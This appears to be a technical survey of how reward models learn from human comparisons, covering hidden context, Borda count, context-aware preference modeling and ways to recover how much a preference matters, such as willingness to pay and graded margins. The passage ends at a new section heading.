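A reward model can learn that a nurse and a child need different answers only if something in the recorded prompt distinguishes them. Suppose the painkiller question reaches a general assistant with no system prompt. Half the labelers assume a nurse is asking and half assume a child is, but the dataset contains only the question, the two answers and each labeler's choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context: anything that affects the judgments but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be the labeler's identity, the labeling instructions, the date, or a momentary error of judgment.

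Let z be the hidden context and p(z|x) its share of the judgments on prompt x. The data then determine only an average:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ in x) = Σ_z p(z|x) σ(r(x,z,y₁) − r(x,z,y₂))

In the example, the reward gap between the detailed answer D and the brief answer C is 2 for a nurse and −1 for a child, so D wins 57 percent of the comparisons. A single gap of 0.30 fits this perfectly, because labelers who all had that gap would produce the same data. Collecting more judgments would only measure the 57 percent more precisely. The fitted gap also differs from the average gap of 0.5, because the 57 percent is an average of probabilities, not rewards.

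If the assistant knew who was asking, it could earn 3 from nurses and 1 from children, an average of 2. Without that information, the best it can do is give everyone D, for an average of 1.5. Comparisons can favor giving everyone a worse answer instead.

### When the worse answer wins most comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A minority need the information badly. The following rewards are one way to put numbers on this:

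| Students | Share | Reward for grant information | Reward for other content | Probability of preferring other content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Low-income | 20% | 10 | 0 | Below 0.001 |
| Average | | 2 | 0.8 | 0.58 |

Grant information has the higher average reward but loses 58 percent of the comparisons. Low-income students already pick it almost every time, so a higher reward can barely increase how often they pick it. Raising their reward from 10 to 100 would raise the average reward for grant information from 2 to 20 but change the 58 percent by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

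If every student preferred the other content by a gap of 0.34, the comparisons would look the same, but the other content would be the better choice. No method that uses only these comparisons can choose correctly in both cases. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this problem arises even with one prompt and two responses, unless the probability of a choice is a linear function of the reward gap. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for labelers who never make mistakes. For any deterministic learning method, there is some population for which the method, even with unlimited comparisons, ranks responses differently from their average rewards.

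Numerical ratings don't have this problem, because a model fitted to them by least squares converges to the average reward. But the average isn't always the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous.

### Borda count

With two responses, standard preference learning favors whichever one wins more often. With more than two, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted it in the 18th century. A response's Borda count is the average probability that labelers prefer it to another response:

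Borda count of y = average over y′ of P(y preferred to y′)

The proof that Halpern and colleagues give is short. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero, which requires that

average over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Borda count of y

If we count a response's comparison with itself as a tie, the left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A higher Borda count therefore means a higher score. The result assumes that labelers compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each response any score.

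Suppose 60 percent of labelers assume that a nurse is asking, and rank D first, C second and a flat refusal last. The other 40 percent assume a child, and rank C first, the refusal second and D last. If they always choose according to these rankings, the results are:

| Response | Wins against D | Wins against C | Wins against the refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, detailed | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
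| C, brief | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

D beats each of the other responses by a majority, but C has the highest Borda count because no labeler ranks it last. The best-fitting reward model scores C above D by 0.31, so it predicts that 58 percent of labelers prefer C to D, when only 40 percent do.

D ranks first if the developer leaves the refusal out of the data, and C's lead grows if the developer adds several rewordings of it. Halpern and colleagues explain that near-duplicates are common because language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words. One remedy gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, but the developer must decide how to measure similarity.

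Borda count tends to favor broadly acceptable responses over ones that some people love and others hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues show why it can differ from the average reward. If labelers choose without error, Borda count replaces each reward with its percentile among the responses in the same hidden context, then averages the percentiles across contexts. A low-income student's reward of 10 for grant information therefore counts only as a first-place ranking. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) finds that, in a linear model with normally distributed data, standard reward learning similarly gives less weight to people with stronger preferences.

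Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings agree when hidden context shifts each response's reward by an independent random amount from the same distribution, under a mild condition on that distribution. The painkiller example doesn't qualify, because who is asking affects the reward for D but not for C.

These results carry over to trained policies. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), RLHF puts all of the policy's probability on the response with the highest Borda count as the penalty for straying from the reference model weakens. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization also follows Borda count.

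*Distortion of AI Alignment* also limits how much average reward this can cost. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and labelers choose with probability σ(s × reward gap), where a larger s means less noise. The highest possible average reward is then at most

[(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))]²

times that of the response with the highest Borda count. This is 1.17 for s = 1 and 6.4 for s = 5. Noisier labelers give a better guarantee because their choice probabilities are closer to a linear function of the gap. After dividing the rewards by 10, the Pell Grant example has s = 10. The limit is then 25, and the actual ratio is 2.5.

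A similar loss can occur when the model itself can't tell queries apart, as *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) shows with a worked example.

### What disagreement can reveal

Disagreement among labelers isn't enough to detect hidden context when their choices are anonymous and forced. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that such choices determine only the overall balance between two responses. An even split could mean that everyone chooses at random, that two groups consistently disagree, or that nobody has a preference and the form required an answer.

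Asking labelers the same question twice helps distinguish disagreement between labelers from inconsistency in each labeler's answers. In the original painkiller example, where half of the labelers assume a nurse is asking and half assume a child is, two different labelers disagree 49 percent of the time. If each labeler keeps the same assumption, a labeler's first and second answers differ only 30 percent of the time. If all labelers had a gap of 0.30 instead, both rates would be 49 percent. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two rates measures lasting disagreement between labelers. Letting labelers abstain also shows how often they have no preference.

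The method assumes that a labeler's second judgment is independent of the first, so if labelers remember their earlier answers, their disagreement would look more lasting than it is. Even a correct measurement wouldn't explain why labelers disagree. They could have different values or have interpreted the question differently.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't need repeated judgments. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance v, and the predicted probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

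Φ([μ(y₁) − μ(y₂)] / √[v(y₁) + v(y₂)])

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of reward values. In both, a wide distribution suggests that something missing from the data affects the reward.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, in which labelers judged helpfulness in one half and harmlessness in the other. They hid which half each comparison came from and estimated how much of the variation in rewards the recorded text explains. With the normal version, the text explained 89 percent for the helpfulness data alone, 77 percent for the harmlessness data alone and 53 percent for the two combined, so the method detected the missing objective.

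The researchers also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with labelers about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The cautious models ranked each response by a very low percentile of its reward distribution instead of the mean.

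| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, normal distributions, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, fixed list of values, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Most of the benefit came from ranking responses cautiously. When the distributional models ranked responses by mean score instead, they scored the harmful answer higher 31 and 32 percent of the time, more often than the standard model did.

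Caution suits this case because the disagreement was about harm, but it would backfire in the Pell Grant example. Grant information has a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, while the other content has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If both rewards are normally distributed, the first percentile is about −7.3 for grant information and −0.1 for the other content. A cautious chatbot that compared first percentiles would therefore withhold the grant information, even if it had learned the correct means and variances.

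A wide distribution also doesn't show which answer suits which user. A developer who learns that rewards for the detailed painkiller answer vary widely might investigate, or have the assistant ask who the medicine is for. But the developer can't learn from that variation alone that the assistant should give the answer to nurses and not to children.

### Judging responses in a stated context

The alternative is to record the context, such as who is asking, with each judgment. The data then determine the gaps of 2 and −1 separately, and a model can learn a rule that depends on the recorded context. Labelers must judge by that context instead of their own assumptions, and the assistant needs the same information when it answers.

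Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied this approach early on in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They divide the task into choosing a context for the ambiguous prompt and then judging the responses given that context. A person can supply the context, or a model can infer it.

They also derive a limit on the total error. Let Δ be the average reward gap between two responses, Δ_z the gap in context z, and p(z|x) the probability of that context given the prompt. A hat marks an estimate. Since Δ is the sum of p(z|x)Δ_z, adding and subtracting Σ_z p(z|x)Δ̂_z gives

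Δ − Δ̂ = Σ_z p(z|x)(Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ_z Δ̂_z[p(z|x) − p̂(z|x)]

and therefore

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z|x)|Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| |p(z|x) − p̂(z|x)|

The first sum on the right is the error in judging responses within each context, and the second is the error in guessing the context. Suppose nurses and children are equally common, but a model estimates the chance of a nurse as 70 percent and the gaps as 1.5 and −1. The two sums are 0.25 and 0.5, so the total error is at most 0.75. The actual error is only 0.25 because the mistakes partly cancel.

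A more detailed context makes it easier to judge responses, but the context itself is harder to guess. In the extreme case, the context could be "the preferred response is D", which would make judging trivial and leave all the difficulty in guessing the context. Pitis and colleagues expect useful contexts to fall somewhere in between, such as a user profile that applies to many prompts.

### The preference-reversal dataset

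To test the judging step, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to create over 20,000 examples in matched pairs. Each pair has one prompt, two responses and two contexts, each favoring a different response. In one pair, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, which suits a student in a nutrition class, while the other covers the economics of the topping and suits a student preparing for a business competition.

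Each context is either a criterion, which states directly what the response should do, or a scenario, which describes the user's situation. A model that ignores the context gets about half of the examples right. People who checked 100 examples agreed with the intended answer 97 percent of the time for criteria and 95 percent for scenarios.

| Model | No context | With criterion | With scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
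| UltraRM, 13 billion parameters | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral after fine-tuning, 7 billion | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Every model used the context, but most did much worse with scenarios, where they had to work out what the user needed. The last model is the Mistral reward model after fine-tuning on about 34,000 examples from the dataset's training portion and UltraFeedback. It also improved from 68 to 79 percent on a separate benchmark in which the system prompt determines the better response, so the ability wasn't limited to the kind of example it trained on.

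Another test showed that models could partly ignore even a blunt instruction. Pitis and colleagues took conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and added a context that asked for bad responses and told the model to rate them higher. A model that followed this instruction would usually disagree with the original human choices. With the added context, UltraRM's agreement with those choices fell only from 77 to 72 percent. The fine-tuned Mistral model's agreement fell from 77 to 52 percent, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 72 to 39 percent.

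Choosing the right context was a separate difficulty. When GPT-4 guessed a context for the ordinary Chatbot Arena conversations, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose only from 77 to 78 percent. It reached 91 percent when GPT-4 had seen which response the person chose, but that context may have given away the answer.

A few of a user's earlier choices can provide context without revealing the choice to be predicted. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the test examples as five imaginary users, then infer each user's profile from a small sample of that user's other choices. The fine-tuned model predicted the users' preferences with 53 percent accuracy without a profile, 64 percent with a profile inferred from two choices, 76 percent with one inferred from 32, and 80 percent with the true profile. Real people may be less consistent than simulated users. The dataset is also mostly in English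 and contains only single-turn conversations.

### How well do newer reward models use context?

Models still fall well short on later tests. On RMGAP, even the best models picked the right one of four responses only about half the time, though the responses differed clearly. Zhou and Li varied five aspects of style, each on a five-level scale, and required any two responses to differ by at least eight levels in total. On pairs, the Skywork model was 73 percent accurate for chat and safety prompts but 66 percent accurate for reasoning prompts. When Qwen3-235B ranked all four responses at once, it gave the same order under three phrasings of a request only 16 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the Skywork model.

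Models also have trouble finding the relevant facts in a long profile. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 288 user profiles from answers to the World Values Survey and preferences about style. Each profile had about 200 statements of values and four of style. The best model's accuracy rose from 42 percent without a profile to about 75 percent with one. When it received only the relevant statements, its accuracy was over 99 percent, partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly with those statements. When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the six models favored style by an average of 33 percentage points.

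*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well reward models do without a user's profile. The researchers had a language model write one response that met a user's particular needs and another that avoided them. The best accuracy in any category was 76 percent. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance results to overlap between personal needs and general quality. Human ratings support this, since the responses that avoided the user's needs also scored somewhat lower on helpfulness. The researchers withheld the profiles by default because adding them in raw form made standard reward models less accurate, so these scores don't measure how well a model can use context.

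Some personalized reward models receive examples of a user's past choices instead of a description. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested such models by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on those examples, which should make the user appear to have the opposite tastes. However, 86 percent of the predictions that were originally correct stayed the same. The models were still using the examples in some way, since including them raised a Qwen model's training accuracy from 48 to 97 percent on one dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on cues such as which questions the user had asked, instead of which responses the user preferred.

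Their solution is to build the direction of each choice into the reward model. For every past choice, they adjust a small set of the model's weights W:

W ← W + ηv(k₊ − k₋)ᵀ

Here k₊ and k₋ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction associated with higher reward, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Swapping the labels reverses the adjustment, so any use of the examples depends on which responses the user chose. The method improved accuracy by up to 5.9 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

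## Can comparisons tell which contexts matter more?

Suppose the prompt records whether a nurse or a child is asking, and labelers compare the painkiller answers in both contexts. Their choices show that the detailed answer D is better in the hospital tool and the brief answer C is better in the homework app. But their choices may not show whether giving C to the nurse is worse than giving D to the child. That depends on the prompt scale, which is how large the reward gaps in one context are relative to those in another.

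### Where the scale matters

The scale matters when a model can't give the best response everywhere. If the two contexts are equally common, a model that can't read the system prompt should always give D, which is better by 0.5 on average with the rewards used so far. But suppose the gap in the app is −4 instead of −1 and labelers there are four times as noisy. They still pick C 73 percent of the time, so the comparisons look the same, but C is now better by 1 on average.

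The scale also matters when training penalizes the policy for diverging from a reference policy. If the reference gives two responses equally often and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better response 73 percent of the time for a gap of 1 and 98 percent for a gap of 4. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference is 0.11 for the smaller gap and 0.60 for the larger one. If labelers' noise made both gaps look like 1, the policy would give the better response 73 percent of the time in both contexts.

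Doubling the gaps in every context has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can correct a scale error shared by all contexts by adjusting β. But no single β can correct gaps that are too small in one context and accurate in another.

### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training algorithm can always find the best available model using only choices between responses to the same prompt. The proof needs only two models and two prompts, with each model giving the better response to a different prompt. Two developers could agree about which response is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would collect identical datasets, however large, so the algorithm would pick the same model for both, and that model would be the wrong one for one of them.

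One of their illustrations compares two models on three prompts. The first corrects a dangerous medical error, improving one answer by 100, and the second improves the wording of the other two answers by 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts.

A second result shows what information is missing. If a developer's preferences between models satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, some reward r represents them through the total

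U(π) = Σₓ Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y)

Here r also reflects how common each prompt is, because the sum has no separate weights. Whitfill and Slocum prove that another reward r′ represents the same preferences between models exactly when

r′(x,y) = a · r(x,y) + b(x), with a > 0

The offset b(x) can differ between prompts, but the factor a must be the same for all of them. Both totals are linear in the policy's probabilities, so if they rank all policies the same way, one must be an increasing straight-line function of the other, with some slope a. The difference r′ − a·r must then have the same total for every policy, which is possible only if it doesn't depend on the response.

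The offsets don't change which model is best here, because contexts arrive independently. Giving every prompt its own factor a(x) would also leave noiseless comparisons the same, but it can change which model is best. The axioms rule out preferences about patterns across prompts, such as wanting similar questions to get consistent answers.

### Queries as voters

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* describes a pretrained model as a set of strategies, such as answering directly or checking each step, and post-training as learning which strategy to use for which queries. There are far more possible queries than the model can tell apart, so it may have to use one strategy for many queries even if it can read all of them.

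Choosing that strategy resembles an election in which the queries are voters and the strategies are candidates. Noiseless comparisons show how the strategies rank on each query, as a ballot would, but not how much the choice of strategy matters for that query. The rankings can conflict even if all labelers agree, because different queries call for different strategies.

The paper's main example has a compromise candidate. With numbers filled in, the utilities could be:

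| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Strategy C has the highest total utility, although it isn't the best for any single query. Standard preference learning follows Borda count, which gives A 4 points, C 3 and B 2, so it picks A. If C's utilities were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 instead, all the comparisons would be the same, but C's total would be 1.3 and A would be the right choice.

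Careful reasoning may be a compromise of this kind. Backtracking to check earlier steps makes answers to easy problems longer, but it can correct mistakes on hard ones. For 50 math and reasoning questions, the researchers paired a correct answer that included backtracking with a correct answer that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the labeler, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs. Because both answers were correct, the comparisons reflected the length that backtracking adds but not its main benefit, which is correcting answers that would otherwise be wrong.

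The loss from choosing the wrong strategy can be large. For any pretrained model with m strategies and any training algorithm, the paper proves that there are utilities for which the best achievable model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √m. This holds even with unlimited noiseless comparisons and with utilities that add up to 1 for every query. The proof divides the queries into groups that every model obtainable by training treats similarly, then makes a different strategy best for each group. The result is a worst case, so it doesn't predict how much a typical developer would lose.

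Noise doesn't necessarily help. Suppose labelers choose between responses with positive utilities u₁ and u₂ as follows:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = u₁ / (u₁ + u₂)

The paper proves that the worst-case factor then grows at least in proportion to m, this time without requiring the utilities to add up to 1. The model is still Bradley-Terry, with a reward of log u, so adding an offset to a prompt's rewards multiplies all of that prompt's utilities by a constant. Utilities of 0.8 and 0.4 give the same choice probabilities as 0.02 and 0.01. For a developer who wants to maximize the average of u, the usual prompt offset is therefore an unknown scale on each prompt's utilities.

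A small amount of cardinal feedback, which measures how much better one response is than another, can prevent most of the loss. The paper cites a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor using a number of cardinal judgments proportional to (log m)². People could give these judgments by flagging especially bad responses or saying how strong particular preferences are.

### Does disagreement show what is at stake?

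One reply to these results is that real labelers are noisy, so the amount of disagreement can show the size of the reward gap. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that this works under two conditions. The link function, which turns a reward gap into a choice probability, must be known, and its slope must stay above some positive number over the range of possible gaps. The learner can then compare each outcome repeatedly with one fixed outcome, convert the share of wins into a reward gap, and use the result in ordinary reinforcement learning.

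Measuring a gap takes more comparisons where the link function is flatter. With the logistic function, 100 comparisons measure a gap of 2 as precisely as about 1,600 measure a gap of 5, or about 231,000 measure a gap of 10. The largest gaps are the hardest to measure because labelers almost always agree about them.

If the link function is unknown, even exact choice probabilities may not show whether a gamble is better than a certain outcome. Wang and colleagues give an example with three outcomes. Labelers prefer the best to the middle one 70 percent of the time, the middle one to the worst 80 percent, and the best to the worst 90 percent. A logistic link fits these choices with rewards of 0.85, 0 and −1.39, while a link made of straight lines fits them with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble that leads to the best outcome 61 percent of the time and to the worst 39 percent is worth 0.02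 less than the middle outcome with the logistic link, but 0.005 more with the other. The same problem would arise with a training update that moved 61 percent of answers from the middle outcome to the best and the rest from the middle to the worst.

Knowing the link function still isn't enough if noise depends on how hard a comparison is. Whitfill and Slocum point out that labelers would almost always reject a response with an obvious spelling error in favor of an otherwise identical one, and would almost always reject dangerous medical advice in favor of accurate information. The Bradley-Terry model would assign both improvements the same reward gap.

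If a serious error is hard to spot, the comparisons could even rank it below a trivial one. Suppose 98 percent of labelers choose the response with the correct spelling, but only 60 percent choose the one with the correct dose, because few know the dose. The fitted gaps are then 3.9 and 0.4, so training would treat the spelling as nearly ten times as important as the dose. Agreement among labelers reflects the stakes only if more serious mistakes are easier to spot.

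### Scale and taste in choice modeling

Economists and market researchers have long faced this problem. If β measures how much people care about each attribute of an option, their choices determine only the product αβ, where the scale α falls as the noise in those choices rises. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, Swait and Louviere (1993) warned that two datasets can yield different coefficients even if people's tastes are identical in both. They proposed a test for whether the coefficients differ only by a common factor.

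Such a test could show that every reward gap in the homework app is half the corresponding gap in the hospital tool, but not whether this is because the choices in the app matter half as much or because the labelers there are twice as noisy.

*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* tries to separate scale from tastes by letting each vary randomly among people. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that such attempts are misguided. The data determine only the distribution of the product αβ, so a model with separate distributions may fit better just because it allows more shapes for that distribution. They accept that extra measurements could separate scale from tastes.

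Information about the task may help separate noise from stakes. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* notes that choices can become noisier as tasks become more complex, and treats this as a difference in behavior, not in preferences. A developer could estimate how noise varies with prompt length, for example, but using that estimate as a correction would require assuming that stakes don't also vary with prompt length.

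Taking ratios avoids the problem. If α multiplies the coefficients for both travel time and cost, it cancels when we divide the time coefficient by the cost coefficient. The result is the amount of money a person would pay to save a minute.

The same idea works for prompts. Suppose labelers choose between the better response with a fee f and the worse response for free. If we measure rewards in units of money, then

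P(paying for the better response in x) = σ([gap in x − f] / τ(x))

where τ(x) is the amount of noise. Half of the labelers pay when the fee equals the gap, however noisy they are. With a gap of 2 and ordinary noise in the hospital, they switch at a fee of 2. With a gap of 4 and four times as much noise in the app, they switch at a fee of 4. Each choice still concerns one prompt, but the fee gives both contexts a common unit, provided that money is worth the same in each.

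### Willingness to pay for a better response

Whitfill and Slocum skip the repeated choices and ask for the amount directly. A labeler states the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. The reward model then minimizes the squared difference between its reward gap and the stated amount w:

(r(x,y₊) − r(x,y₋) − w)²

They prove that, with unlimited accurate data of this kind, maximizing the learned reward selects the best available model. The proof assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the labeler. They also use this squared loss in a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that they call cardinal DPO.

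Their dataset contains over 25,000 judgments of responses from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. Labelers reported that stating an amount took about 6 to 10 percent longer than making an ordinary choice. One example with a high value, 6.34, involved a question about common data structures, and the rejected response was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". Another with a low value, 0.13, involved two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

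The amounts are a rough measure of stakes because nobody paid them, only five labelers took part, and labelers agreed with one another about 67 percent of the time in a small check. The researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation to put labelers on a common scale. This removes differences in how freely people name large sums, but also any real differences in how much they care.

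Labelers may also state low amounts because they don't understand a problem. For example, a labeler who doesn't recognize a dangerous dose may offer little to have it corrected. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) analyzes a related measure, the payment a person would require to switch options. In the setting the paper studies, this payment reflects how well the person understands the choice, although economists often treat it as the strength of a preference.

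Whitfill and Slocum compared the learned reward gaps with stated amounts on held-out data. Cardinal DPO's mean squared error was 56 percent lower than DPO's. But cardinal DPO is trained to minimize this error, so it could do better just by getting the typical size of the amounts right.

They then ran three training experiments. The most direct one used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Training set the mixture of the two models. If each model has one fixed response to each prompt, ordinary DPO favors the model that wins on more prompts, while cardinal DPO favors the one with the larger total amount.

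Cardinal DPO favored a model that labelers liked at least as much as the other in 90 percent of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83 percent. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92 percent for Cardinal DPO and 33 percent for DPO. The researchers piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the difference may be inflated.

The second experiment used a reward model in place of people. DPO learned only which response had the higher reward, while cardinal DPO also learned the size of the gap. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and cardinal DPO improved the average reward by about 50 percent more than DPO did. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. However, the reward model that supplied the labels also scored the results, and its labels had none of the noise found in amounts stated by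 real people.

The third experiment used the same kind of model, trained on the human data. The first five rows of the table show how often each model favored the response that labelers preferred.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons weighted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
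| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO got about as many comparisons right overall, but it got more of the important ones right and fewer of the stylistic ones. We would expect this if it gave up some improvements in style to fix more serious problems. However, the results have no error bars, and the gain in accuracy weighted by stated amount ranged from 4 to 28 percentage points depending on β. The two methods also use different loss functions, so the amounts may not explain the whole difference. Training with the squared loss and the same amount for every comparison would have tested this.

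### Other signals of strength

Some datasets ask labelers to grade each preference, for example as slightly or much better. Developers have used these grades to require larger reward gaps, to weight the loss or to soften the labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticizes these methods because none of them models how people assign grades. It instead uses an ordinal regression model, which predicts the strength of held-out preferences to within one level about 85 percent of the time.

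But a grade may not mean the same thing in every context. A labeler might call one poem much better than another and one dose recommendation only slightly better than another, even though the choice of dose matters more.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, work out when grades could reveal the noise in a context. They treat each grade as a known margin m, in units of reward, and give each comparison the score

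s = [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − m] / τ(x)

Suppose the comparisons are D over C, C over a flat refusal, and D over the refusal, with margins m₁, m₂ and m₃. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels all the rewards:

s₁ + s₂ − s₃ = (m₃ − m₁ − m₂) / τ(x)

If all three margins are 1, the result is −1/τ(x), which determines the noise. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, the result is zero for any amount of noise, so it does not determine the noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove that the scores determine τ(x) exactly when the margins cannot be written as differences between fixed numbers, one for each response.

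A single comparison never meets this condition, and most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' data have only one pair of responses. Labelers don't report the scores s either, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a developer could recover the noise from real grades. In practice, the team estimates a scale from features of the prompt, using one small network for all prompts.

Learning this scale instead of using a constant raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against DPO from 57 to 65 percent on 800 test prompts, judged by a reward model. But a win rate counts every prompt equally, so it doesn't show whether the model did better where more was at stake. Khorasani and colleagues also caution that their scale may reflect difficult tasks, unclear instructions or errors in the models used to estimate it.

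ResponseRank, the method from Kaufmann and colleagues that ranks comparisons by outside evidence of strength, doesn't need that evidence to have meaningful units. It groups comparisons for which the evidence should mean the same thing, such as those by one labeler, and ranks them within each group. Suppose a labeler chose faster in the hospital than in the app, which suggests a stronger preference in the hospital. If g_H and g_K are the predicted reward gaps in favor of the chosen responses, the model gives this ranking the probability

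[e^(g_H) / (e^(g_H) + e^(g_K) + 1)] · [e^(g_K) / (e^(g_K) + 1)]

The 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero and pushes both predicted gaps to be positive. With gaps of 2 and 1, this ranking has a probability of 49 percent, and the ranking with the app first has a probability of 22 percent. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. With more comparisons, training compares gaps from different prompts, which provides information about the prompt scale.

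Kaufmann and colleagues tested three kinds of evidence on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. Ranking comparisons by how much the labelers agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. Ranking them by how strong the labelers said their preferences were raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times didn't help, perhaps because the labelers also had to answer other questions about each pair.

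Agreement among labelers was the most helpful evidence, but high agreement may mean that a comparison was easy. Inferring strength from noise has the same weakness. RewardBench 2 also mostly compares responses to the same prompt, so higher accuracy on it doesn't show that gaps from different prompts have the right relative sizes. Kaufmann and colleagues tested trained policies only on simulated control tasks, not on language models.

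### Can a more capable model avoid the trade-off?

The prompt scale doesn't matter if a model's response in each context can be set independently and training doesn't penalize differing from the reference. The average reward is then highest when the reward in each context is highest. Multiplying the rewards in a context by a positive number doesn't change which response is best there, so noiseless comparisons are enough to identify the best responses. The impossibility results don't apply in this case because they require trade-offs between contexts.

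Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that real models make trade-offs. During a DPO training run, they tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 of them ended higher than it began.

But disagreement among labelers could produce the same pattern. In the original homework app, 27 percent of labelers pick D. Even a model with exactly the right reward gap would have a loss of 1.31 on those judgments, up from 0.69 at the start of training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a lack of capacity forces a model to get worse on one prompt to improve on another.

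A penalty for straying creates a trade-off even for a model with unlimited capacity. As Whitfill and Slocum note, penalizing the divergence from the reference is equivalent to limiting it. The policy therefore has a fixed amount of divergence to divide among contexts. Suppose two equally common contexts have reward gaps of 1 and 4, and the reference gives both responses equally often in each. At β = 1, the optimal policy has a total divergence of 0.71. The table compares three ways of dividing that amount:

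| Gaps assumed in training | Better response where the true gap is 1 | Better response where the true gap is 4 | Total gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73% | 98% | 2.16 |
| Equal | 89% | 89% | 1.97 |
| Reversed | 98% | 73% | 1.41 |

All three policies favor the better response in both contexts, so a test that checked only which response each one favors would rate them equally. A smaller β would reduce the differences between them, because every policy could then give the better response almost always. But it would also let the policies exploit errors in the learned reward more.

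More capacity also can't supply context missing from the prompt. If the prompt doesn't show whether a nurse or a child is asking, the assistant must still trade off one user's needs against the other's, so the relative size of the two reward gaps matters however capable the assistant is.

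## Which patterns across contexts cannot be scored one response at a time?

A reward function scores each response in its own context, and a policy's value is the sum of those scores. Some goals don't fit this form because whether a response serves them depends on the model's other responses. For example, a developer may want a model to treat mirrored political requests alike, to blame the same person in a dispute whichever side is asking, or to show some behavior 30 percent of the time.

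### Two prompts and two responses

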